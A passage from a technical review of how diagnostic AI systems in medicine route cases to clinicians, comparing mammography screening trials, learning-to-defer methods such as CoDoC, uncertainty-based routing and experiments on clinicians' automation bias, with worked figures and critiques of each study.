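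In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, MASAI's rule would add work, because every woman would still have one reader and about 7% would have a second. The Dutch rule could still save readings there, but Verboom told AJMC (2025) that its figures would probably not apply exactly to single-reading countries such as the United States.

Reducing the number of readings also doesn't reduce reading time by the same proportion. If an uncertain examination takes 25% longer to read than a certain one, handing the certain examinations (38.1% of the total) to the model would save only 33% of reading time. Uncertain examinations could plausibly take longer, because younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain predictions, and dense tissue can hide tumours. Neither study measured reading time. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations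 an hour, and estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work among the trial's first 80,000 women.

### What each design can show about the other

The table compares the main results. In cells with two figures, the first is for the design with AI and the second is for double reading.

| | MASAI | Dutch study |
|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | randomised trial | simulation with past decisions |
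| Examinations sent to two radiologists | highest risk, about 7% | highest uncertainty, 61.9% |
| Who decides the others | one radiologist | the model |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.6 and 6.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 21 and 19 | 23.6 and 23.9 |
| Reduction in workload | 44.2% of readings | 38.1% of examinations |

The detection rates can't show that risk routing is better, because radiologists in MASAI saw the risk scores and marks, whereas those in the Dutch study had read the mammograms years earlier without the model. If the Dutch radiologists had seen the model's output on uncertain examinations, they might also have found more cancers, or they might have relied on it too much.

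Unlike a simulation with past decisions, the MASAI trial could detect changes in how radiologists work. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the system and learned to trust it. Radiologists' behaviour could also change under the Dutch rule, since they would see only examinations for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

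The simulation also relies on guesses about what would have happened to some women. Women whom the radiologists cleared but the model would have recalled had no further tests at the time, so any cancers they had are in the records only if doctors found them later. The dataset contained only 34 interval cancers, so it gives little information about cancers that both the radiologists and the model would have missed.

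MASAI's safety results do not apply to women whose mammograms no radiologist reads. Radiologists reading alone found 36 of the first 244 cancers in the AI group, and they could recall women who reported symptoms such as a lump. These symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls after single reading, and a model that reads only images would not have this information.

The rules also divide the cancers differently. In MASAI's first analysis, cancers were about 70 times as common among women with two readers as among women with one. In the Dutch study, uncertain examinations had 8.6 cancers per 1,000 and certain ones had 9.8. About two fifths of all the cancers were in examinations that the model would have decided alone. Many of these must have had high malignancy scores, so the result depends as much on the model's confident recalls as on its confident clearances.

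Differences between the programmes make the comparison weaker still. The Swedish women were aged 40 to 80 and had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022 on GE equipment. The Dutch mammograms were up to two decades older and came from a single screening unit with Hologic equipment. The two studies also used different models. Neither study estimated which mammograms a radiologist was likely to misread. CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer to clinicians, tries to do this.

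MASAI has no random baseline either. Everyone in its control group had double reading, so the trial compares the whole AI-supported procedure with ordinary screening. Testing the routing rule would require a third group, in which radiologists saw the same scores and marks but a random 7% of women had a second reader.

### Replacing or combining opinions

Both designs start from the model's prediction, but routing can also start from the radiologist's own doubt, as in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists in Iran with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 cases, 60 of them with cancer. They gave an answer before and after seeing a model's output and could mark a case as uncertain.

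Ahmadinejad and colleagues then compared ways of reaching a final answer. Under the replacement rule, the model's answer replaced the radiologist's whenever the radiologist was uncertain. Under the union rule, the more suspicious of the two answers became final, unless the radiologist had found nothing to report.

| Final answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 67.3% | 87.3% |
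| Radiologist after seeing the model's output | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| Replacement | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Union | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Model alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Replacement improved both measures compared with the radiologists alone and lowered the recall rate from 18.9% to 15.9%. The union rule found many more cancers but raised the recall rate to 25.8%. The study's abstract gives the union rule's specificity as 91.1%, but the detailed results and the recall rates show that this figure belongs to replacement. Ahmadinejad and colleagues also count uncertain answers a second way, which lowers the sensitivity of the radiologists alone to 54.8% and makes the gain from AI look larger.

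They recommend replacement where avoiding recalls is important, and the union rule where a missed cancer matters much more than a recall. The figures would not carry over to ordinary screening, because one in five cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 examinations in the Swedish and Dutch studies. The test also left out cases that experts had called "probably benign", which are often hard to judge. The union rule's specificity would mean 185 false alarms per 1,000 cancer-free cases, compared with about 15 in MASAI.

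## Can a model learn when the clinician will do better?

Uncertainty routing depends only on the model's chance of being wrong, so it gives two patients with the same predicted risk the same priority, even though a review may help one much more than the other. Suppose the model gives two patients a risk of 0.5 from their chest X-rays. One has an old scar that a radiologist would recognise from earlier scans, and the other has a faint shadow that radiologists misread half the time. On average, reviewing the patient with the scar prevents half an error, while reviewing the patient with the shadow prevents none. Learning to defer tries to distinguish such patients by training the routing rule on clinicians' past answers as well as the model's.

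### The loss to minimise

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express this aim as a single loss. For each patient, let r be 1 if the patient goes to the clinician and 0 if not. Let e_model be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define e_clinician in the same way. In the simplest version,

L = average over patients of (1 − r) × e_model + r × (e_clinician + c)

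Here c is the penalty for each review, measured in errors. At c = 0.05, for example, the hospital would accept up to 20 reviews to prevent one error. Minimising L means sending clinicians the patients whose gain from review (the model's expected loss minus the clinician's) is greater than c.

Researchers can't train a neural network on this loss directly. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But L counts whole errors and all-or-nothing routing decisions, so a small change in a weight usually leaves L unchanged and doesn't show which direction would lower it. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of L. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising L, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any rule.

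### "Defer" as an extra answer

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis. For a yes-or-no condition, the network has three outputs (yes, no and defer), converted into shares that add up to 1. Write s(correct) for the share of the correct diagnosis and s(defer) for the share of "defer". The loss for one training patient is

loss = −log s(correct) − (1 − e_clinician) × log s(defer)

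The first term rewards the network for a high share on the correct diagnosis. The second rewards a high share on "defer", but only for patients whom the clinician diagnosed correctly. After training, the patient goes to the clinician if "defer" has the largest share.

To see why this works, let p be the patient's true probability of having the condition, and a the probability that the clinician is right about patients with the same data. With enough training data, the shares settle at

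s(yes) = p / (1 + a), s(no) = (1 − p) / (1 + a), s(defer) = a / (1 + a)

All three shares have the same denominator, so "defer" wins when a is larger than both p and 1 − p, that is, when the clinician is more likely to be right than the model. For a patient with p = 0.7 and a clinician who is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, and the patient goes to the clinician. If the clinician is right only 60% of the time, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model decides. This version leaves out the cost c, but Mozannar and Sontag show that the method can include it.

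Consistency is a limited guarantee because real networks can't represent every rule and real data sets are finite. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also points out that minimising a surrogate loss of this family may not find an error-free combination of classifier and router, even if one exists within the chosen type of network.

### Training together or in two stages

Training the classifier and the router together can make the classifier fit the patients whom the clinician diagnoses less well, at the expense of its accuracy on the others. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 simulated data sets with two groups of patients. The simulated expert was as accurate as possible on one group, and the classifier was too simple to fit both. When the classifier's training left out the cases the expert got right, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval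 3.7 to 9.1) than training separate models of the diagnosis and of the expert's accuracy. When those cases were included, joint training only matched the separate models.

They also compared three routing rules at every review share, using chest X-rays with five possible findings. The first rule used only the model's confidence, which amounts to uncertainty routing. The second compared separate estimates of the model's and the radiologist's chances of being right, and the third used joint training. The simulated radiologist was always right on X-rays that showed support devices and right 70% of the time on the others. Joint training gave the highest AUROC for the combined system and uncertainty routing the lowest. With each rule at its best review share, the AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher with joint training than with separate estimates, depending on the finding.

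When the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all X-rays, uncertainty routing did as well as the separate estimates, as the earlier theory predicts. But in the other tests, the size of the separate estimates' advantage depends on an artificial pattern in the simulated radiologist's mistakes. Real radiologists' mistakes probably don't follow a single feature that a network can easily detect in the image.

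*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes two-stage deferral, in which developers first train the predictor in the ordinary way and then train a separate deferral function. The predictor can't specialise in the cases it will keep, but the approach suits medicine, where regulation or a manufacturer's ownership rights often prevent a hospital from changing a model.

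Neither approach sets the review share by itself. Changing the penalty for deferral alters the share by an amount that is hard to predict. Mozannar and Sontag instead subtracted the larger of the two diagnosis outputs from the "defer" output, ranked all patients by the result and sent the top of the list to clinicians, which for a 20% share means the top fifth. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro object in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) that this requires outputs for every patient before the first decision. A screening programme could work in daily batches, but an emergency department would need a cut-off based on earlier patients, and its review share would then vary from day to day.

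### Learning from past mammograms: CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a two-stage system that works with a model the hospital cannot change. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested it in breast and tuberculosis screening in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and the final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome, but it never uses the image.

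From these facts, CoDoC estimates at which scores the clinicians do better than the model. Take a range of scores below the model's cut-off, where the model would clear every woman. Sending this range to clinicians makes a difference only for women they would recall. It helps those who have cancer and harms those who don't. The objective for this range then becomes

benefit of deferring = λ × (recalled women with cancer / all women with cancer) − (1 − λ) × (recalled women without cancer / all women without cancer)

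where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on sensitivity. Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and λ is 0.5. In a range just below the cut-off, clinicians recalled 12 women with cancer and 30 without. Deferring that range adds 12 percentage points of sensitivity and costs 0.3 points of specificity, so clinicians should decide. In a range of very low scores, they recalled one woman with cancer and 300 without. Deferring would add 1 point of sensitivity and cost 3 points of specificity, so the model should decide.

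Cancers are rare in screening, so many different cut-offs can look equally good on past cases. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores before it chooses the range to defer. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as a direct search for the best cut-offs when the set of past cases was large, but it did better on new patients when the set contained only 26 cancers.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Radiologists had read all the mammograms years earlier. The table also includes a calculated result for sending a random third of the mammograms to double reading, which is about the share that CoDoC sent.

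| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model, with a random third sent to double reading (calculated) | 65.8% | 94.6% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for high specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for high sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
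| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set for high specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC, used with double reading in its high-specificity setting, gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, with equivalent cancer detection. The specificities in the table imply a smaller reduction, about a fifth (from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer). Radiologists' work fell by 66%, from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7. CoDoC also did much better than the calculated random draw. The test doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from learning about the radiologists, because it didn't compare CoDoC with uncertainty routing at the same review share.

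Dvijotham and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that CoDoC with a single radiologist can outperform double reading while using only 15% of that radiologist's usual workload. Its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The study counted a loss of up to 5 points as "non-inferior", but a screening programme might not accept such a loss.

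CoDoC also improved specificity with another developer's model at a hospital in New York, reaching 90.9% compared with 84.5% for radiologists alone. Sensitivity was the same, at 96.7%, and there were 53% fewer readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figures are uncertain. Like the Dutch study, all these tests used past decisions, so they can't show whether radiologists would behave differently with CoDoC in use.

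### When the radiologist has nothing to add

For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems. They used data from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half to tune CoDoC and half to test it. A chest X-ray determined who should have a genetic test of their sputum, and the genetic test result served as the correct answer. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

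| AI system | Sensitivity, AI alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, AI alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For systems 1 to 3, CoDoC raised specificity with little change in sensitivity, and radiologists read roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays. Systems 4 and 5 also gained specificity but lost at least one percentage point of sensitivity. A hospital could make a similar trade by raising the AI's cut-off, without paying for any radiologist's time.

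Dvijotham and colleagues then tested whether a better rule could have helped systems 4 and 5. They let CoDoC defer patients in up to ten separate score ranges and tuned it on the test patients themselves, which gives an unrealistically favourable result. Performance was still very close to that of the AI alone. There was almost no score at which these radiologists did enough better than the AI to be worth consulting, so no rule based on the score alone would have helped much. A router that also used the image or the patient's symptoms might still find people for whom a radiologist would help.

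A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for any reviews. If even a rule tuned on the test cases gives no gain, a rule based on the score won't help future patients, unless the patients, the model or the clinicians change.

### Learned deferral and uncertainty on retinal photographs

CoDoC is simple to train because it learns from a single number per patient. Networks with a "defer" output have more to learn, and Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) found in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* that these networks can be unreliable. They compared two learned methods with five measures of uncertainty on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. One learned method trained the classifier and the "defer" output together. The other trained an ensemble and then a small network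 that used the ensemble's predictions and uncertainty.

Three of the uncertainty measures were closeness to 0.5, ensemble disagreement and the dropout spread. The other two, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG, draw the network's weights at random from a distribution and measure how much the predictions vary. The Bayesian neural network learns this distribution, while SWAG estimates it from the values the weights take during training. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images not deferred.

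Both learned methods improved this score at first, but one got worse after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. The two-stage method mostly deferred images with glaucoma, regardless of whether it would have classified them correctly. Accuracy rose steadily as more images were deferred using closeness to 0.5, the Bayesian network or SWAG, but fell with dropout.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added noise or blur to the test images so that they differed from the training data. Blur had little effect on most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network continued to improve as they deferred more, and the two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate. They also tried photographs from a different camera, but none of the models classified these well enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral rules.

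This study can't show whether knowledge of clinicians' errors helps, because it used no clinicians' answers and gave every deferral the same penalty. Under a constant penalty, a learned method can at best reproduce Chow's rule, which is a form of uncertainty routing. The results are better evidence that these methods are hard to train and control. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten versions of each method with different deferral penalties, and small changes in the penalty caused large changes in the share of patients deferred. Ranking patients by the "defer" output, as Mozannar and Sontag did, might make that share easier to set, but it wouldn't correct a network that defers the wrong patients.

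The two-stage method had looked better in its original test. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) compared it with a single network with a "defer" output on four diagnostic tasks. When detecting fluid around the lungs, the two-stage method had to defer 36% of patients to reach an F1 of 0.96 on those it retained, while the single network had to defer 69%. The difference between the two-stage method and plain uncertainty routing was much smaller. For heart attacks, they deferred 49% and 51% of patients, respectively, to reach an F1 of 0.90.

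On the other tasks, uncertainty routing could send few or no patients to clinicians. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the 50 networks in an ensemble split their votes, and the networks usually agreed. On the X-ray tasks they were unanimous for every patient. An alternative measure based on the networks' probabilities didn't help, but its formula counts only the probability of disease, so it rates patients as most uncertain at a risk of about 0.37 instead of 0.5. The comparison therefore put uncertainty routing at an unnecessary disadvantage. Liu and colleagues also used equal numbers of patients with and without each condition, which may partly explain why their method did worse on the glaucoma data. They had no clinicians' answers either, and calculated their overall scores as if the human were always right.

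### Deferral with optional AI guidance

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) add a third choice for the router. Besides leaving a case to the AI or sending it to a radiologist, the router can send it to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. The main data set has 324 chest X-rays and answers from up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one average radiologist.

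| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologist with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Deferral without guidance | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional guidance | 97.5% |

The version with optional guidance deferred 38.2% of cases. But a router whose only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, was just as accurate. That router doesn't use the X-ray, so it makes the same choice about a given finding for every patient. The gain could therefore come entirely from dividing the 14 findings between the AI and the radiologists, rather than from choosing patients. If even one finding always goes to a radiologist, a radiologist has to open every X-ray, so a deferral rate of 38.2% doesn't mean that 61.8% of patients need no review.

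The failure of ordinary deferral is also puzzling. Sun and colleagues report that the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on some findings and less accurate on others, so choosing the better of the two for each finding should have beaten both overall. They suggest that the router overfitted the small data set. If so, some of the apparent benefit of guidance may come from comparing it with a poorly trained router.

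On two larger data sets, ordinary deferral did beat the AI and the radiologists. Its accuracy was 95.0% and 95.3%, compared with 98.8% and 96.9% for deferral with guidance. These data sets contained no answers from radiologists who had seen the AI's output, so Sun and colleagues simulated those answers. The accuracy with guidance therefore depends partly on the simulation's assumptions.

Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first test of learning to defer on real medical data with human annotations. That claim is too broad, because CoDoC had already learned from radiologists' recorded decisions on mammograms and tuberculosis X-rays, and Nguyen and colleagues had used real readers' labels on chest X-rays and tissue images. A narrower claim may hold, since CoDoC routes patients by the AI's score alone, whereas the newer routers can also use the image and the finding in question while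 the AI stays fixed. Using radiologists' real answers with and without AI help as separate options also appears to be new.

### Getting clinicians' answers, and sharing the work

Methods that learn about clinicians need those clinicians' answers on training cases. Screening programmes with double reading already record these answers, but elsewhere a hospital may have to pay for them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the standard approach with several experts requires every expert to label every training image. Their method works with incomplete labels by alternating between two steps. It estimates the missing answers and which expert, or the AI, is best suited to each case, then retrains the AI, the router and a model of each expert on the completed data.

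The test used tissue images labelled by two experts, who were right on 91% and 87% of them, and deleted some of the experts' labels. The score is system accuracy, averaged over all possible shares of images sent for review. During training, the simple method in the table routes each image only to the AI or to experts who labelled it.

| Experts' answers missing | Simple method | Method of Nguyen and colleagues |
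|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 30% | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| 70% | 87.1 | 88.4 |

With 70% of the answers missing, the score fell by only about one point. It was higher with 30% missing than with complete data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. A router trained on complete data can favour the person who happened to do best in training, even if that person does worse later.

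Hospitals also need routers to work for clinicians who joined after the router was trained. CoDoC treats all readers at a site as one workflow, so it needs no separate data on each person. In the English data, it improved the sensitivity, specificity or both of every reader whose decisions it had not learned from. The average gains were 5.4 points of sensitivity and 0.9 points of specificity. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) describes another approach, which doesn't require experts to label the training images.

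A router that identifies the most accurate expert may send that person most of the work. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set lower and upper limits on each expert's share during training. They compared routing with and without equal shares on the tissue images, this time with a third expert who was right 99% of the time. The AI was meant to decide a quarter of the cases.

| | Expert 1 (91% accurate) | Expert 2 (87%) | Expert 3 (99%) | AI (82%) | System accuracy |
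|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on experts | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| Equal shares | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small and recommend equal shares, partly because an overworked expert may become less accurate. They cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. But equal shares raise the system's error rate from 2.58% to 3.65%, or about two fifths more errors. They would make up for this only if they prevented at least as many errors due to fatigue, which the experiment didn't measure.

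The limits also control the review share only approximately. In a test with two experts, the AI was supposed to decide 50% of the images but decided 54% to 55%. At that rate, a hospital that had planned 500 reviews per 1,000 patients would leave about 40 to 50 reviews unused.

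## Do clinicians do better on the patients the model finds uncertain?

Researchers call it complementarity when routing does better than both the model and the clinician alone. This is possible only if the two make mistakes on different patients and the routing rule can find the patients on whom the clinician does better. Doing better than the unaided clinician is a lower standard. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies meet it because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, who could have improved just by following all of its advice.

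Dividing patients between the model and the clinician can't prevent errors on patients they would both get wrong. Suppose the model is wrong about 178 of 1,000 patients and the clinician about 164. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong about roughly 29 patients, and a rule that always picked whichever was right would leave only those errors. If they are both wrong about 150 patients, the same rule would leave 150 errors, only 14 fewer than the clinician alone.

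### When the model and the doctors find the same patients hard

A model may be uncertain because a case is hard, and the same case may be hard for a doctor. In Konuk and colleagues' ovarian ultrasound data, both the model and the doctors made more errors as the model's certainty fell. But the model's error rate rose faster, from below the doctors' to above it, so the doctors were more accurate on the patients about whom the model was least certain.

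An invented hospital shows what follows from such curves. The table ranks 1,000 patients from the least certain prediction to the most certain.

| Patients | Model's errors | Clinician's errors | Total errors if clinicians review everyone up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 90 | 60 | 148 |
| 201–400 | 50 | 40 | 138 |
| 401–600 | 24 | 28 | 142 |
| 601–800 | 10 | 20 | 152 |
| 801–1,000 | 4 | 16 | 164 |

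The hospital has the fewest errors, 138, when the clinician reviews 400 patients. Reviewing 400 patients chosen at random would leave about 172. Each review beyond 400 adds errors on average, because the clinician is less accurate than the model on the remaining patients.

The clinician is wrong about 16% of all patients but 30% of the first 200. If the hospital planned with the overall rate, it would expect the first 200 reviews to prevent about 57 errors, but they would prevent only 30. Uncertainty routing still picks the right patients here, because the gain from review is largest in the first group and falls steadily after that. If the clinician found the uncertain patients much harder than the others, uncertainty routing could do worse than choosing patients at random, as in the earlier retinal example.

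In the ultrasound study, the best share of cases to send to doctors depended on the model. F1 for the whole system was highest when doctors decided about 5% of cases with the temperature-scaled model, and 40% with the model trained by SVGD, a method that trains several networks together and keeps them different from one another. The SVGD model was weaker on its own (F1 of 0.741, compared with 0.787), so there were probably more patients on whom doctors did better than the model.

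Konuk and colleagues also tested the models on images from hospitals and ultrasound machines not represented in the training data. On these images, the models no longer outperformed the doctors, and the best results required more referrals. On images from unfamiliar machines, referral raised F1 by about 4% over either the models or the doctors alone, and took 75% less of the doctors' time than reading every image. These results are probably somewhat favourable, because the study reports each model using the uncertainty measure that gave the lowest joint error. A hospital would have to choose the measure and the share of images to review before it knew the diagnoses.

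### A small study of brain surgery

The two error curves may also never cross. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* (Kernbach, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether surgery for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, will remove all of the tumour visible on a scan, leave less than 10% of it, or leave more. The study compared a human expert with the model on four groups of five patients, chosen by how confident the model was and whether it was right.

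The expert was wrong about four of the five patients with the model's least confident wrong predictions, and about four of the five with its least confident correct predictions. Sending these ten patients to the expert would have corrected one error and added four. The sample had equal numbers of right and wrong predictions by design, so it can't show how often the model is wrong when its confidence is low. If the expert errs on 80% of such patients, referral helps only when the model errs on more than 80% of them. Ten patients and one expert are too few to estimate either rate well.

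Kernbach and colleagues then followed ten new patients. The expert alone had an accuracy of 54%, the model 73%, and an expert who could see the model's prediction and an explanation of it 94%. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If the expert's and the model's errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about 12% of patients, so even someone who always picked the correct answer when either gave it would be right only about 88% of the time. Reaching 94% would require their errors to overlap even less, or the expert with the model's help to find correct answers that neither had given alone. With ten patients, chance could plausibly explain the result, and the confidence interval for the combined approach runs from 80% to 100%. Kernbach and colleagues describe the test as a pilot and call for larger studies.

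### Radiologists with and without the model's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, from an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone, with a model's predicted risks, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Judged against the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists, the model was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

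The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the model's predictions did not. The predictions improved assessments when the model was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, at predicted risks between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. In that range, radiologists without the model's prediction did better than the model alone, as uncertainty routing requires.

To explain why advice did harm, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combine it with their own judgment. Apart from a constant, the equation that fits best is

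log-odds with advice = 0.87 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the model's evidence ratio

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The evidence ratio is how many times more often the model gives this prediction to patients with the disease than to patients without it. For example, if a radiologist estimates a 30% risk and the model's prediction has an evidence ratio of 4, the equation without its constant gives a new estimate of about 41%.

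Whether 41% is too low or too high depends on what the model detected. If its evidence is entirely new, Bayes' rule gives 63%, so the radiologist has changed the estimate too little. If the model only responded to a shadow the radiologist had already considered, the estimate should stay at 30%, and the radiologist has counted the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

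The gains and losses from advice nearly cancel out. In the roughly one quarter of assessments where the theory predicted that advice would help, the advice moved the radiologists' estimates 0.11 closer to the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In the rest, it moved them 0.03 to 0.04 further away.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide cases among the model alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the model's prediction. When a missed diagnosis was considered harmful enough, the best division involved radiologists in half of the cases, and in most of these they did best without the prediction. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best division would have given them the prediction far more often.

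These calculations support sending radiologists the cases the model is uncertain about, without its prediction, but they have two weaknesses. If most of the five specialists make the same mistake, it counts as the correct answer, which could favour radiologists over the model, although Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with other standards. The participants also didn't know that a routing rule might have selected their cases, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this could change what radiologists expect of a case.

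### Why most studies of human-AI teams don't test routing

Reviews of the wider research give different impressions, depending on the standard used. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits from clinicians working with AI. But researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and they defined effectiveness inconsistently.

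Results for human–AI combinations look worse when the comparison is with whichever of the two does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments in medicine and other fields, found that on average the combination did not do better than the better of the human and the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 studies and argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because the experimental designs paid too little attention to how people learn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

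In most of this research, people receive the AI's advice and then give the final answer. Agarwal and colleagues' results show how such a team can fail even when the person knows something that the AI doesn't. If the hospital instead divides patients between clinicians and the AI, clinicians don't see the AI's predictions for their patients, so they can't misuse them or benefit from them. The average result for advice is therefore weak evidence for or against routing.

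The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses because people and AI made systematically different errors. This supports the first condition for complementarity. But the study used written case descriptions and had several opinions on every case, so it doesn't show that a model's uncertainty would identify the cases where a single clinician does better.

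### Does a clinician decide a referred case like any other?

Tests that use past decisions, such as those of CoDoC and the Dutch mammography study, assume that clinicians would decide a referred case as they did when no model was involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the experiment with 259 clinicians mentioned earlier. They gave each clinician nine written cases from a set of 45, each describing a real patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its main causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. For each patient, the clinicians estimated the likelihood of each condition and chose treatments.

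Every clinician assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, and 134 saw a version that withheld some of them. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. Clinicians saw a message in place of each withheld prediction saying that the model deferred to them. The model's predictions for the patient's other conditions could stay visible.

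The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. A false positive here means treating a patient for a condition they don't have, and a false negative means failing to treat one they do have.

| | Treatment accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

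Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding those predictions recovered 5 of those points. The remaining gap of 7 points could be due to chance. Withholding returned the false positive rate to its level without AI, but the false negative rate stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions.

How much withholding helps therefore depends on how much worse a missed condition is than a false alarm. For 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, these rates give 71 errors with no AI, 96 with the predictions shown and 83 with them withheld. If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, as in the earlier ADNEX example, the total harm is equivalent to 319, 424 and 419 false alarms. Withholding then removes almost none of the harm from the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than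 overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, but they don't give a ratio.

They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the message didn't mean this. They may also have given more weight to the conditions with visible predictions because those came to mind more easily. The second explanation wouldn't apply if a hospital hid all the model's output for a referred patient. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which either showed or hid the AI's whole output, found that deferral could reduce the harm from wrong advice.

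Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than without AI. Among those who had, it was 2 points higher. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians.

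Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could also have contributed to the extra false negatives. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions is more reliable than the comparison with no AI because it used random assignment.

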